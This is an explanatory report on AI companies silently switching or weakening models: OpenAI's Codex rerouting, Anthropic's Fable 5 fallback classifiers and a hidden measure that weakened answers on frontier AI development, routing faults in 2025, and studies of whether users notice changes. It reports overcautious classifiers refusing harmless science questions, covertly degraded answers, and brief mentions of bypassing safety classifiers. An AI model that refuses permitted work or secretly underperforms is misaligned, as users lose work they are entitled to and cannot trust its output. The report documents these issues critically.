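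OpenAI had disclosed the policy, but not very prominently. The system card mentioned that some high-risk traffic would go to a less capable model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced the verification programme on 5 February, warned developers in a passage on automated monitors that they "may be impacted by these mitigations", but did not explain that their requests could go to a different model. Notices inside the product came later. When OpenAI wrote its developer page, only a test version of its command-line tool displayed a message about rerouting, and the company promised to add one to all its other clients within days.

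Some users discovered the rerouting from their logs. The forum post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) describes a subscriber who noticed on the afternoon of 12 February that the model had become much slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found a completed response labelled gpt-5.2-2025-12-11. According to a later update, the rerouting returned even after the subscriber had verified their identity.

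The log is much better evidence than the feeling that prompted it, but it covers only one response and doesn't show why the switch happened. OpenAI's description of the policy makes the user's explanation plausible. The company also wrote that API request logs would show which model responded, so a switch could be recorded there even if the interface didn't show it.

A bug at OpenAI apparently flagged some users for cyber abuse by mistake, according to connorshinn, a commenter in a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter. Connorshinn added that OpenAI seemed to have fixed the bug. This account is second-hand and does not include how many users were affected or how long the bug lasted. Another commenter objected to paying for one model and getting a worse one.

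It is less clear than it sounds that GPT-5.2 was the weaker hacker. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 80% of the scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, and the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 solved 47%. Irregular, an outside security company, got different results:

| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 86% | 100% |
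| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 72% | 80% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 53% |

Irregular ran the two models with different supporting software, so this comparison is rough. OpenAI's scenarios were also longer and closer to a complete attack. Still, rerouting helps only if the replacement is less useful to an attacker, and these results suggest that the benefit may have been small for some tasks. A wrongly flagged programmer lost whatever advantage GPT-5.3-Codex had in ordinary programming, regardless of how the two models compared at hacking.

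OpenAI expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic", though they could affect every request from a restricted account. The company acknowledged that the verification programme would not suit everyone and planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests. It also asked users to report mistaken rerouting through a feedback command, which helps only if users know their requests have been rerouted.

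### Two kinds of safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and went only to vetted partners, while Fable 5 went to the public with extra classifiers. Requests to Fable 5 that concerned cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or *distillation* (the use of one model's answers to train a competing one) went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) promised that users would see a notice every time this happened.

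Anthropic made these classifiers deliberately cautious, accepting that they would catch harmless requests so that it could release the model quickly. It sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, arguing that an answer from Opus was far better than a refusal. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a fallback, though it no longer did by the time the article appeared.

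Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Outside testers saw higher rates because their tests contained more science than ordinary conversations. One of them, Artificial Analysis, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Another, Vals AI, found that Fable refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

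Vals AI tested "Fable 5" on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the fallback to Opus 4.8 enabled, it scored 93.18% and ranked second. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure, the score dropped to 55.56% and the rank to 94th. The difference implies that Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of all the questions. A chemist using Fable 5 with fallbacks could therefore be getting answers mostly from Opus 4.8, even though more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

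The notice also varied by product. In Anthropic's apps, users would see which model had answered. The API blocked the request by default and returned a reason, but developers could choose to receive a fallback answer instead. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch as a separate event in the log rather than in the answer, so testers who collected only the answers could mistake Opus's work for Fable's. Showing that Claude Code switched models without notice therefore requires the session log as well as the answers.

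For a fourth subject, the development of frontier AI models, Anthropic chose a different measure. It did not send these requests to another model. Fable 5 still answered them, but Anthropic made the answers less effective without telling the user. The original wording, preserved by Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, gave examples of the targets: systems for the first stage of training a large language model, systems for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. It also named three possible methods:

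- *Prompt modification* changes the text that the model receives.
- *Steering vectors* are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* trains a small number of weights and leaves most of the model as it was.

This second measure changed the model's behaviour without routing requests to another model. Fine-tuning comes closest to substitution, since a model with some retrained weights is not quite the original, but Anthropic stated that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly reported that researchers had found Fable quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model, and that the documentation did not disclose it. Anthropic had disclosed the measure on page 13 of a 319-page system card, where critics found it.

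Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. An AI laboratory could therefore have received weakened answers regularly while nearly every other customer received none. If the affected organizations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the measure would weaken 30% of the answers they received. They may have sent more, which would lower that percentage.

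Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) gives a safety rationale for the restriction. The company worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic argued that technical enforcement would avoid giving an advantage to the developers most willing to break them.

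The reaction was immediate and mostly hostile. On 10 June, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the measure visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). It apologized for having "made the wrong tradeoff" and said that, starting that week, requests flagged for frontier AI development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 like other flagged requests. On 11 June, it changed the system card to match and recorded the revision in a changelog. The card no longer contains the paragraph that caused the outcry, so readers who want the exact wording have to rely on copies such as Willison's.

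### Visible and invisible safeguards

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the measure. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, so Anthropic could release the model sooner and with very few false positives.

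The argument about probing is sound but incomplete. Suppose that each rewording of a forbidden request has a 5% chance of getting past the classifier. Someone who sees a notice after each failure can keep trying, and after 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance that at least one has worked and will know which. Without notices, they would have 50 answers and no easy way to tell which are at full strength. A classifier that shows notices therefore has to compensate by blocking more of the requests close to the forbidden ones, many of which are harmless. Anthropic's spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives after the change.

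But the same reasoning would justify hiding the safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, which Anthropic had chosen to show. Anthropic had offered rewards for breaking the cybersecurity classifiers, and more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no *universal jailbreak*, a method that makes a model respond as if it had no safeguards, though Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic had apparently not prepared the classifier for AI development to the same standard. This seems to be why it treated that safeguard differently, hiding it instead of delaying the release or refusing such requests.

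Hiding a safeguard also makes its errors harder to find. People who see a notice can report a mistake, and Anthropic asks them to do so. A researcher who gets a subtly worse answer about training code will probably blame the model, or themselves, and report nothing. A low number of complaints would therefore be weak evidence that false positives were rare. Anthropic could still have estimated the error rate by reviewing flagged requests, but outsiders would have had to trust its estimate.

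A mistaken flag may also waste less time when the user can see it. A visible fallback to Opus may take a minute of the user's time, because the user knows to rephrase the question or try another service. An unmarked bad answer can end up in a program and take a day to debug. With those invented figures and an eight-hour day, a visible safeguard could flag 480 times as many harmless requests as a hidden one before it wasted more time.

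After Anthropic announced that it would secretly weaken some answers, even people working on machine learning who were unaffected by the measure had to wonder whether each disappointing reply had been weakened. Nathan Lambert, who researches openly released models, wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically misaligned". Understanding AI reports a related worry that academics could no longer trust their measurements of the model or use it for public-interest research.

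Other critics objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought that "secret sabotage" strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who once helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that the policy would slow research on diseases such as cancer wherever that research involved AI.

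The reversal doesn't answer these objections, because Anthropic still restricts the same subject. Willison welcomed the notices but wanted the company to drop the category. This is also the category where Anthropic's stated concern is hardest to separate from its commercial interest. Stopping a customer from building a rival model may both reduce a danger and protect the company's business, whereas stopping one from designing a virus brings little commercial gain. Customers can't tell which motive determined the threshold, but a visible notice at least lets them see how often the restriction affects them and take their work elsewhere.

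Another argument for discretion with emotional messages is that a person who has just written about a death might take a notice about "sensitive content" as a rebuke. OpenAI could reasonably have worried about this, though Turley's statement does not mention it. But a discreet label beside the answer would have avoided most of the problem and told GPT-4o's users why the tone had suddenly changed.

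### Fallbacks after the disputes

Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June after a US government export-control directive. Before Fable 5 returned, someone reported a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. In its announcement of the return, Anthropic wrote that the method had exposed only routine defensive work. But it said it had trained a new classifier that blocked the method over 99% of the time. Blocked requests would go to Opus 4.8, and users would be notified.

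By autumn 2026, the newer Claude models had their own fallbacks, and the replacement depended on the original model and the subject. The table combines information from Anthropic's help page for Opus and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

| Subject of the flagged request | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
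| Biology with possible harmful uses | Opus 5 | No fallback; safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's | Opus 5 |
| Frontier AI development | An Opus model | No fallback | Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | An Opus model | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

According to Anthropic, its apps, including Claude Code, notify the user when the model has switched and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Users can check this themselves. They can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user decides whether to rephrase it or send it to the weaker model.

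After a flagged message switches Claude to a weaker model, the conversation stays on that model unless the user changes it back. A biologist who misses the notice could get answers from Opus 5 all afternoon because of one question about toxins. Switching back may trigger another fallback if the flagged message is still in the conversation, so Anthropic recommends editing the message first. ChatGPT's emotional routing, by contrast, chose a model for each message separately.

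Anthropic also considers "account trust signals" for Opus 5 and 5.5 so that it blocks fewer legitimate requests, and it runs verification programmes for security and life-science organizations. These measures probably reduce mistakes overall, but they give people whose organization can apply for verification an advantage over, for example, an independent researcher with the same question.

A wrong flag can also cost money. Where usage is billed, Anthropic charges for requests that its classifiers for biology, distillation and frontier AI development flag, even when it blocks them before the model has written anything. Anthropic says that this discourages coordinated attacks and that its false-positive rates are lowest in these categories. It charges separately for the fallback model's answer, at that model's price, and credits part of the extra cost of switching.

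On the API, developers have to set up fallbacks themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a reason for stopping and status code 200, which normally means success. A program that checks only the status code will treat the blocked request as answered.

OpenAI has moved away from automatic switching, at least for GPT-5.6. When a request in Codex looks risky, the user sees a message that the request needs additional safety checks, which may take longer. If the answer passes, the same model continues; otherwise, the user sees "This content can't be shown". During the wait, Codex may let the user retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, but OpenAI says Codex "will not silently switch models through this control".

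OpenAI may still temporarily run the extra checks on everything an account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, whatever the subject, if many of the account's recent requests look risky. New risky activity can extend this period. A wrongly flagged security engineer would now get slower responses instead of an older model, which is an improvement, especially since the message explains the delay.

OpenAI's assurance covers only the retry option, so it doesn't rule out other silent model switches. OpenAI also wrote it before GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT, where the company planned to introduce the same checks and let activity in Codex affect them. The assurance therefore doesn't establish how ChatGPT handles flagged requests to GPT-6, or whether it still routes any emotional messages to a different model.

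## Requests sent to the wrong servers by mistake

In August 2025 Anthropic began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, and took a month to deploy a fix. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is the main source on this error.

Anthropic was preparing to offer Sonnet 4 with a *context window* (the amount of text a model can work with at once) of one million tokens, and it had set up separate servers for this. On 5 August, some requests meant for the ordinary servers started going to these instead, and the answers got worse. Anthropic didn't explain why servers set up for very long texts did worse on short ones. The reason may be that some methods of extending a context window change how the model tracks word positions in every prompt, however short.

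Both groups of servers apparently ran Sonnet 4, so a log of model names would probably have looked normal. That kind of log exposed the switch to GPT-5.2 in Codex.

### The size of the fault

At first the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change by Anthropic accidentally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour of 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service were much less affected.

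| Platform | Share of Sonnet 4 requests misrouted | Fix complete by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own services | 0.8% from 5 August; 16% in the worst hour of 31 August | 16 September |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.18% at its peak, from 12 August | 18 September |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Under 0.0004%, from 27 August to 16 September | 16 September |

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. That percentage includes both people who had one misrouted message and people who had many. Anthropic did not publish how many misrouted messages the affected users had, which would have shown how much harm the fault did.

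Anthropic began deploying the fix on 4 September. Its status page notice of 9 September, *Model output quality* (2025), listed the fault as resolved and gave 4 September as its end date. But according to the postmortem, the rollout to Anthropic's own platform finished as late as 16 September. Customers who relied on the notice could have started trusting Sonnet 4 again up to a week too early. The notice also said the fault affected "a small percentage" of requests and did not mention routing. Users learned of the 16% and 30% figures only from the postmortem on 17 September.

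### Sticky routing

Some users had much more than 0.8% of their requests sent to the wrong servers, because Anthropic's routing is "sticky", which means that once a server had answered a request, the follow-ups were likely to go to the same server.

Anthropic did not give a reason for this, but it was probably to save computation. A model has to process the whole conversation before each reply, unless the server has kept the intermediate results, in which case it only has to process the new part. According to OpenAI's prompt caching documentation, these results stay on individual machines, so a follow-up saves work only if it reaches a machine that has them. OpenAI therefore routes requests based partly on a code computed from the start of the prompt and partly on how busy each machine is. At OpenAI's usual rates, processing a long opening shared by ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as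 processing it once, instead of ten times as much. The reseller OpenRouter similarly sends later requests to the provider that answered an earlier one if reusing the stored work is cheaper there.

Stickiness doesn't change how many requests go astray, but it changes who gets them. Let *p* be the share of requests that the service misroutes and *n* the number that each user sends. If the service picks a server afresh for every request, then:

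share of users with at least one misrouted request = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.8% and *n* = 100, this is 55%. If the service instead picks a server type once for each user, 0.8% of users have all their requests misrouted and the rest have none misrouted. Anthropic's routing was probably somewhere in between, since the stickiness applied to follow-ups. The middle row below assumes that each user has ten conversations of ten requests and that each conversation stays on one type of server.

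| The service picks a server | Users with at least one misrouted request | Average number of misrouted requests for those users |
|---|---|---|
| For every request | 55% | 1.4 |
| Once per conversation | 7.7% | 10.4 |
| Once per user | 0.8% | 100 |

The 30% figure for Claude Code suggests that routing was quite sticky. If each request had independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, 30% of users would have had at least one misrouted after about 44 requests each. Claude Code can send that many in a single programming task, and the misrouted share was well above 0.8% at the end of August, so independent routing would probably have affected more than 30% of users. This inference is rough, though, because many users may have used Claude Code only occasionally or used other Claude models.

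Sticky routing also leads to contradictory reports from users. Suppose 1,000 people send 100 requests each, 0.8% of requests are misrouted, and 5% of ordinary answers and 15% of misrouted ones are bad. If each request is routed independently, the average user gets 5.08 bad answers instead of 5, and nobody notices. If routing is fully sticky, eight people get about 15 bad answers instead of about 5, and the other 992 see no change. When one of the eight complains online, nearly everyone who replies will truthfully say that Claude is working as usual.

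The eight are also hard to pick out. Among the 992 people whose requests all went to the right servers, about 28 would get ten or more bad answers by chance. So about 36 people would have a similar reason to complain, but only eight of them because of the fault. This fits Anthropic's account that it could not at first tell early August's complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

People who investigated could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. If requests within a conversation kept going to the same servers, a user who gave up and started a new conversation would usually have reached the right ones and might have attributed the improvement to a better prompt. A colleague who tested the same prompt through Vertex AI would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

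### Why the search took weeks

Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, after complaints had become more frequent and persistent. By then two other faults had appeared, both caused by changes Anthropic made on 25 or 26 August.

| Fault | Models affected | When | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August | Worse answers |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August; 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies; obvious errors in code |
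| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Until 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out of consideration |

A bad answer from Sonnet 4 on 30 August could have come from the first fault, the second or possibly the third. Fixing one fault would have reduced the complaints without ending them, which would have made it harder to tell whether the fix had worked. The compiler bug was especially confusing because it appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated things, such as whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

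Anthropic found the Opus fault first. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* records the company's admission that an update to the software that runs the models had made answers worse for 56.5 hours. He thought this was notable because complaints about worse answers often turn out to be unfounded. The Opus notice is dated 29 August, the same day as the load-balancing change that made the Sonnet fault much worse. The Opus fault gave anyone reading new complaints that weekend a recent, confirmed explanation, but it was the wrong one for many Sonnet users. Anthropic did not immediately connect the jump in complaints with the load-balancing change, which it considered routine.

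Anthropic's checks did not catch the decline that users were reporting. Before releasing a change widely, the company ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try the model, and gave the change to a small group of users. One reason Anthropic gave for the failure is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In a programming task, for example, Claude might write a faulty line, see a test fail and correct it. A benchmark that scores the finished program would record a success, even though a user would have seen the mistake and waited longer for the result.

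Privacy rules also slowed the work. Anthropic limits when its engineers can look at conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback. Engineers who read a complaint on a forum often could not open the conversation behind it to see the exact prompt and try to reproduce the problem. Looser rules would have made the search easier but reduced every user's privacy.

### What internal monitoring can detect

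The early fault would have been hard to detect even with a careful benchmark, because 99.2% of requests were going to the right servers. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki et al., 2026) presents a method for telling a real decline from noise. It tests the old and new versions of a system on the same questions and looks only at those that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If quality hasn't changed, each version should be right on about half of these questions.

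Suppose two versions of a model answer the same 1,000 questions, and on 100 of them only one version is right. If the old version is right on 60 of those and the new version on 40, accuracy has fallen by two percentage points. A split at least that bad would happen by chance about 3% of the time, which is reasonable evidence of a decline. If an engineer compared only the overall scores, treating them as independent and with both near 50%, the same fall would appear to happen by chance 19% of the time. With the paired method, which compares the versions question by question, Kübler and colleagues could confirm drops as small as 0.3%.

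As with partial substitution, a test that samples all traffic sees only the average drop, δ = ρ(*a* − *b*), where *a* and *b* are now the scores of the right and wrong servers. From the formula that Kübler and colleagues give for the power of their test, the number of questions needed is roughly:

*N* = *f* × (2.49/δ)²

Here *f* is the share of questions on which the two versions disagree, and 2.49 corresponds to an 80% chance of catching a real drop with a 5% risk of a false alarm. In this example, the wrong servers score ten points lower, an invented figure, and *f* is 10%, which Kübler and colleagues describe as typical. The last row uses 20% because its larger drop requires a higher *f*.

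| What the test samples | Drop | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, with 0.8% misrouted | 0.08 points | About 970,000 |
| All traffic, with 16% misrouted | 1.6 points | About 2,400 |
| Only the wrong servers | 10 points | About 120 |

A drop in quality is far easier to detect by testing each group of servers separately than by watching the average. But this only works if the engineers send short prompts to the long-context servers, and they had little reason to do so if they believed that no short prompts went there. A test that skipped the load balancer and used only the right servers would have shown no drop, however many questions it contained. Anthropic has promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems to catch errors like this one, which suggests that its earlier tests had this gap.

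Anthropic could also have caught the misrouting without measuring quality. A program could have compared the length of each request with the type of server that handled it and raised an alarm if short requests kept reaching the long-context servers. The privacy rules would not have prevented this, because nobody would have had to read a conversation. Anthropic evidently had, or could reconstruct, the records for such a check, since it later reported a misrouting rate on Vertex AI as low as a few requests per million.

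The programmer Mike Hearn made a related criticism on Hacker News, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). He noticed an apparent lack of unit tests, which check that a small piece of software works correctly, and thought Anthropic was planning to rely even more on evaluations instead. He was writing about the compiler bug, but his point applies even better to routing, where the right result is easy to specify.

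Outright failures are much easier to count than misrouted requests, which return an answer instead of an error that software can count. In September 2025 GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, stopped sending Claude requests to a supplier that was having problems and moved them to others. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2025) reports that 0.46% of Claude 4 requests and 7.83% of Claude 3.7 requests failed over about nine hours. The Claude 4 figure is smaller than the share of misrouted requests that went unexplained at Anthropic for most of August.

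### The statement about demand

Many users suspected that Anthropic was lowering model quality to save money or cope with too many customers. Anthropic replied in its postmortem, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." The suspicion was understandable, because Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, acknowledged capacity and reliability problems during much of July and August, according to InfoQ.

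Outsiders could check parts of Anthropic's account. Someone who had saved their conversations could look for stray Thai characters in the last week of August. A developer who had used Sonnet 4 through both Bedrock and Anthropic's own API could compare the answers from 31 August. But nobody outside could verify the shares of misrouted traffic, see the load balancer's settings, or confirm that there were only three faults. Anthropic's notice of 9 September had listed two.

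The denial is even harder to test, because outside measurements could have shown that quality fell, and perhaps when, but not whether anyone intended it. If someone had asked Sonnet 4 the same questions every hour and found worse answers at busy times, the cause could have been deliberate rationing or a faulty load balancer, which may send more requests to the wrong servers when traffic is heavy.

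The statement also covers less than it seems to. Anthropic wrote in its notice about the Opus fault, copied in IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), that it often makes changes to improve efficiency. The corrupted output came from one of these changes. So an attempt to make the models cheaper or faster to run lowered their quality, even if Anthropic never meant it to.

On 9 September the company had made a broader denial, saying it never intentionally degraded quality because of demand "or other factors". It repeated this denial after the Claude Code faults of April 2026, according to the press report *Mystery solved*. Two months later it announced that Claude Fable 5 would secretly give weaker answers about frontier AI development. That policy was unrelated to demand, so it did not contradict the narrower statement in the postmortem, but customers who had taken the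 broader denial as a lasting promise would have been wrong.

### The promised changes

Besides testing continuously in production, Anthropic promised evaluations that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones, and tools that let engineers investigate complaints without compromising users' privacy. It added a check for unexpected characters before each release. It also replaced the calculation behind the compiler bug with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency. The company asked users to keep reporting problems because their examples had helped it find the faults.

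The next known quality fault was much shorter. On 3 November 2025, a small fraction of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers got worse, and Anthropic deployed a fix in just under 20 hours, according to IsDown's *Degraded outputs quality from Haiku 4.5* (2025). The new tests may have helped, but one quick repair is weak evidence of that because some faults are easier to find than others.

### Similar faults at other companies

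OpenAI acknowledged the launch-day fault in GPT-5's router within a day, probably in part because millions of people were trying the new product at once and comparing it with the old one.

Complaints about Codex increased after OpenAI released the model GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025, although its own staff's experience and its main product statistics showed no clear problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the investigation. OpenAI moved all its employees to the same setup as its customers so that they would run into the same faults. It also changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had produced the answer. They then tested each type of hardware separately and checked whether people were more likely to stop using Codex after particular machines had served them.

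Some older hardware did slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it. The team also found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer, which affected under 0.25% of sessions. It found no single large fault that explained the complaints. OpenAI had meant to use the older machines, so this was not misrouting, but it affected users in the same way, because the quality of an answer depended partly on which machine they reached. A similar check, tracing complaints to hardware, might have exposed the problem with Anthropic's long-context servers sooner.

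A bug at Perplexity, an AI search service whose paying subscribers can choose among several companies' models, apparently affected the label showing which model had produced an answer. Some subscribers who had selected Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed worse answers and accused the company of using a cheaper model. According to *Perplexity AI Silent Model Substitution*, a blog post by the software company remio, chief executive Aravind Srinivas replied that Perplexity sometimes uses a fallback model when demand is high, when the chosen model has an error, or to prevent fraud. He said a bug had made the icon under the answer show the selected model instead of the one used, and that Perplexity had fixed it.

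If Srinivas was right, Perplexity substituted the model deliberately and mislabeled it by accident. Perplexity was also openly changing models because of demand, which is close to what Anthropic denied doing. Subscribers asked for a way to turn the fallback off, but Srinivas promised only an accurate icon and experiments with banners. remio speculates that the replacement may have been Claude Haiku 4.5, at about a third of the price.

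*Codex Analytics shows GPT-5.4 for most turns*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes an unconfirmed case. A user reported setting Codex to GPT-5.5 and never choosing GPT-5.4, but OpenAI's usage page attributed most of the user's 8,558 turns in a month to GPT-5.4. The user asked whether OpenAI was rerouting the requests or the page was wrong. Either is possible; as the Perplexity case shows, a company's own display can name the wrong model.

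## What users notice, and what complaints of decline show

Users exposed silent switches in ChatGPT and Codex by finding a model's name in a log or in data that came with an answer. The answers themselves had at most made them suspicious. Experiments suggest that people are generally poor at telling from results alone whether the model behind a service has changed.

### Experiments on noticing

In *What Lies Beneath?* (2025), Mohanty, Lim and Luther gave 252 people portraits from the American Civil War and asked them to find other photographs of the same person. In each of eight trials, a face-recognition model supplied a ranked list of candidates. The software picked the model at random from two Microsoft models, one released in 2017 and the other in 2021. From the second trial on, participants had to say whether the model had changed since the previous trial.

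The old model returned 378 candidates on average and the new one 20, and the new one was much better at putting true matches near the top. Although the screen listed the number of results for both trials, participants were right in only 48.87% of the 1,764 comparisons, about the 50% expected from random guessing.

| | Said "different" | Said "same" |
|---|---|---|
| The model had changed | 56.98% | 43.02% |
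| The model had not changed | 61.62% | 38.38% |

Participants reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and in 62% of the cases where it had not, so the 57% is not evidence that they could detect changes. Nearly every trial used a new photograph, which gave them a reason to see a difference even when the model was the same. One participant thought the model was now taking ethnic features into account, although it had not changed.

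On average, though, participants rated the new model's accuracy at 34 and the old one's at 18 on a scale from −100 to 100, without knowing which was which. They also spent about 17 seconds less on each search with the new model and scrolled through about 12 fewer results. A company that pools ratings and usage data from thousands of sessions could therefore detect a change that no single user could reliably report.

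In a follow-up, ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying portraits from the war, compared the same two models for two weeks. This time they knew there was a new model and could switch between the two with a button. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27, and both for 19. Knowing about the change didn't make them good at describing it. One noticed little difference, another felt that the old model was slower, although both took equally long, and a third suspected that the new model was reading text in the images.

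Chatbots may be easier to tell apart than face searches, because they have a tone and habits, and a regular user may have spent months with one model. But Mohanty and colleagues made noticing easier than in ordinary use by requiring participants to give a verdict after every trial. Chatbot users get no such prompt and rarely see two answers to the same question.

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice a chatbot's word choices without being alerted to them. In the study, 496 participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had secret instructions to prefer one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". Their answers to an open question about the chatbot afterwards showed that only 15 people (3.0%) had noticed its vocabulary, and most of them attributed it to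 regional or personal style.

The chatbot's words still affected people who hadn't noticed them. After a three-minute break, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

The 3% result suggests that people can miss a consistent habit in a model's language even while they are adopting it. It doesn't estimate how many people would notice a swapped chatbot, because this chatbot's words didn't change and the game took up only part of a single session. Someone whose chatbot changes in the middle of a long project can at least compare its language before and after the change.

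People who were asked whether the model had changed reported many changes, while those asked an open question mentioned almost none. If chatbot users behave the same way, a real swap could go unmentioned for weeks. Once someone asked in a popular post whether the model had got worse, many users would say yes, including some whose model had never changed.

### Votes on unchanged models

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied how people judge language models that stay the same. They used 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, the website whose votes were used to train *RouteLLM*'s routers. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

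The analysis included only votes between two models that should not have changed, either dated snapshots such as gpt-4-0314 or models with fixed, published weights. It excluded 23 names that could point to a changing model, then tracked each pair's share of "both are bad" votes over time.

That share averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare directly, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

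Chen and colleagues describe a "both are bad" vote with a simple rule. Let *q*ₐ and *q*ᵦ be the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and *r* the quality that the voter requires. The voter rejects both answers when:

max(*q*ₐ, *q*ᵦ) < *r*

More rejections can therefore mean that voters demand more (a higher *r*), that they look harder and find more flaws (a lower *q*), or that the answers are worse. Harder prompts, worse service from the provider or a change to the website could also lower *q* even if voters stayed the same. The table shows how fast the share rose when the analysis allowed for each of these.

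| Possible cause | Votes or method used | Rise per month, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Adjusted for language, type of task, difficulty and length | 1.57 |
| Harder prompts | Only easy English prompts with no follow-up | 1.30 |
| Worse service | Only OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 |
| Worse service | Only models with published weights | 2.12 |
| Worse service | Only models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
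| Changes to the website | Only the trend between page changes | 1.03 to 2.61, depending on how many changes count |
| Different voters | The same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Different voters | The same voter on the same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 |

The rows on service matter most for the suspicion that companies secretly weaken their models. OpenAI could have weakened its own snapshots, but not a model that another developer had published and someone else was running. Yet pairs of published models had the steepest rise of the three groups. The trend was also shared across models. Of the 18 with enough votes to examine individually, 17 seemed to be getting worse, by 1.40 points a month on average across all 18. Subtracting the monthly changes in pairs that did not include the model being examined reduced that average to 0.19.

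Rankings barely moved in the same period. In 2024, the higher-rated model won 66.5% of the votes that picked a winner, with no upward or downward trend. If one model in a pair had been declining, its rival should have won more often. Even with both answers on the screen, voters preferred the lower-rated model's answer a third of the time. They were choosing the answer they liked rather than trying to identify a model, but someone who sees only one answer has less evidence for judging which model wrote it.

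Stable rankings are limited evidence against decline, because two models that declined at the same pace would keep the same ranking. The ranking also wasn't stable in 2023, when the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points, though that figure is based on few votes. The conclusion that voters changed depends on all the checks together.

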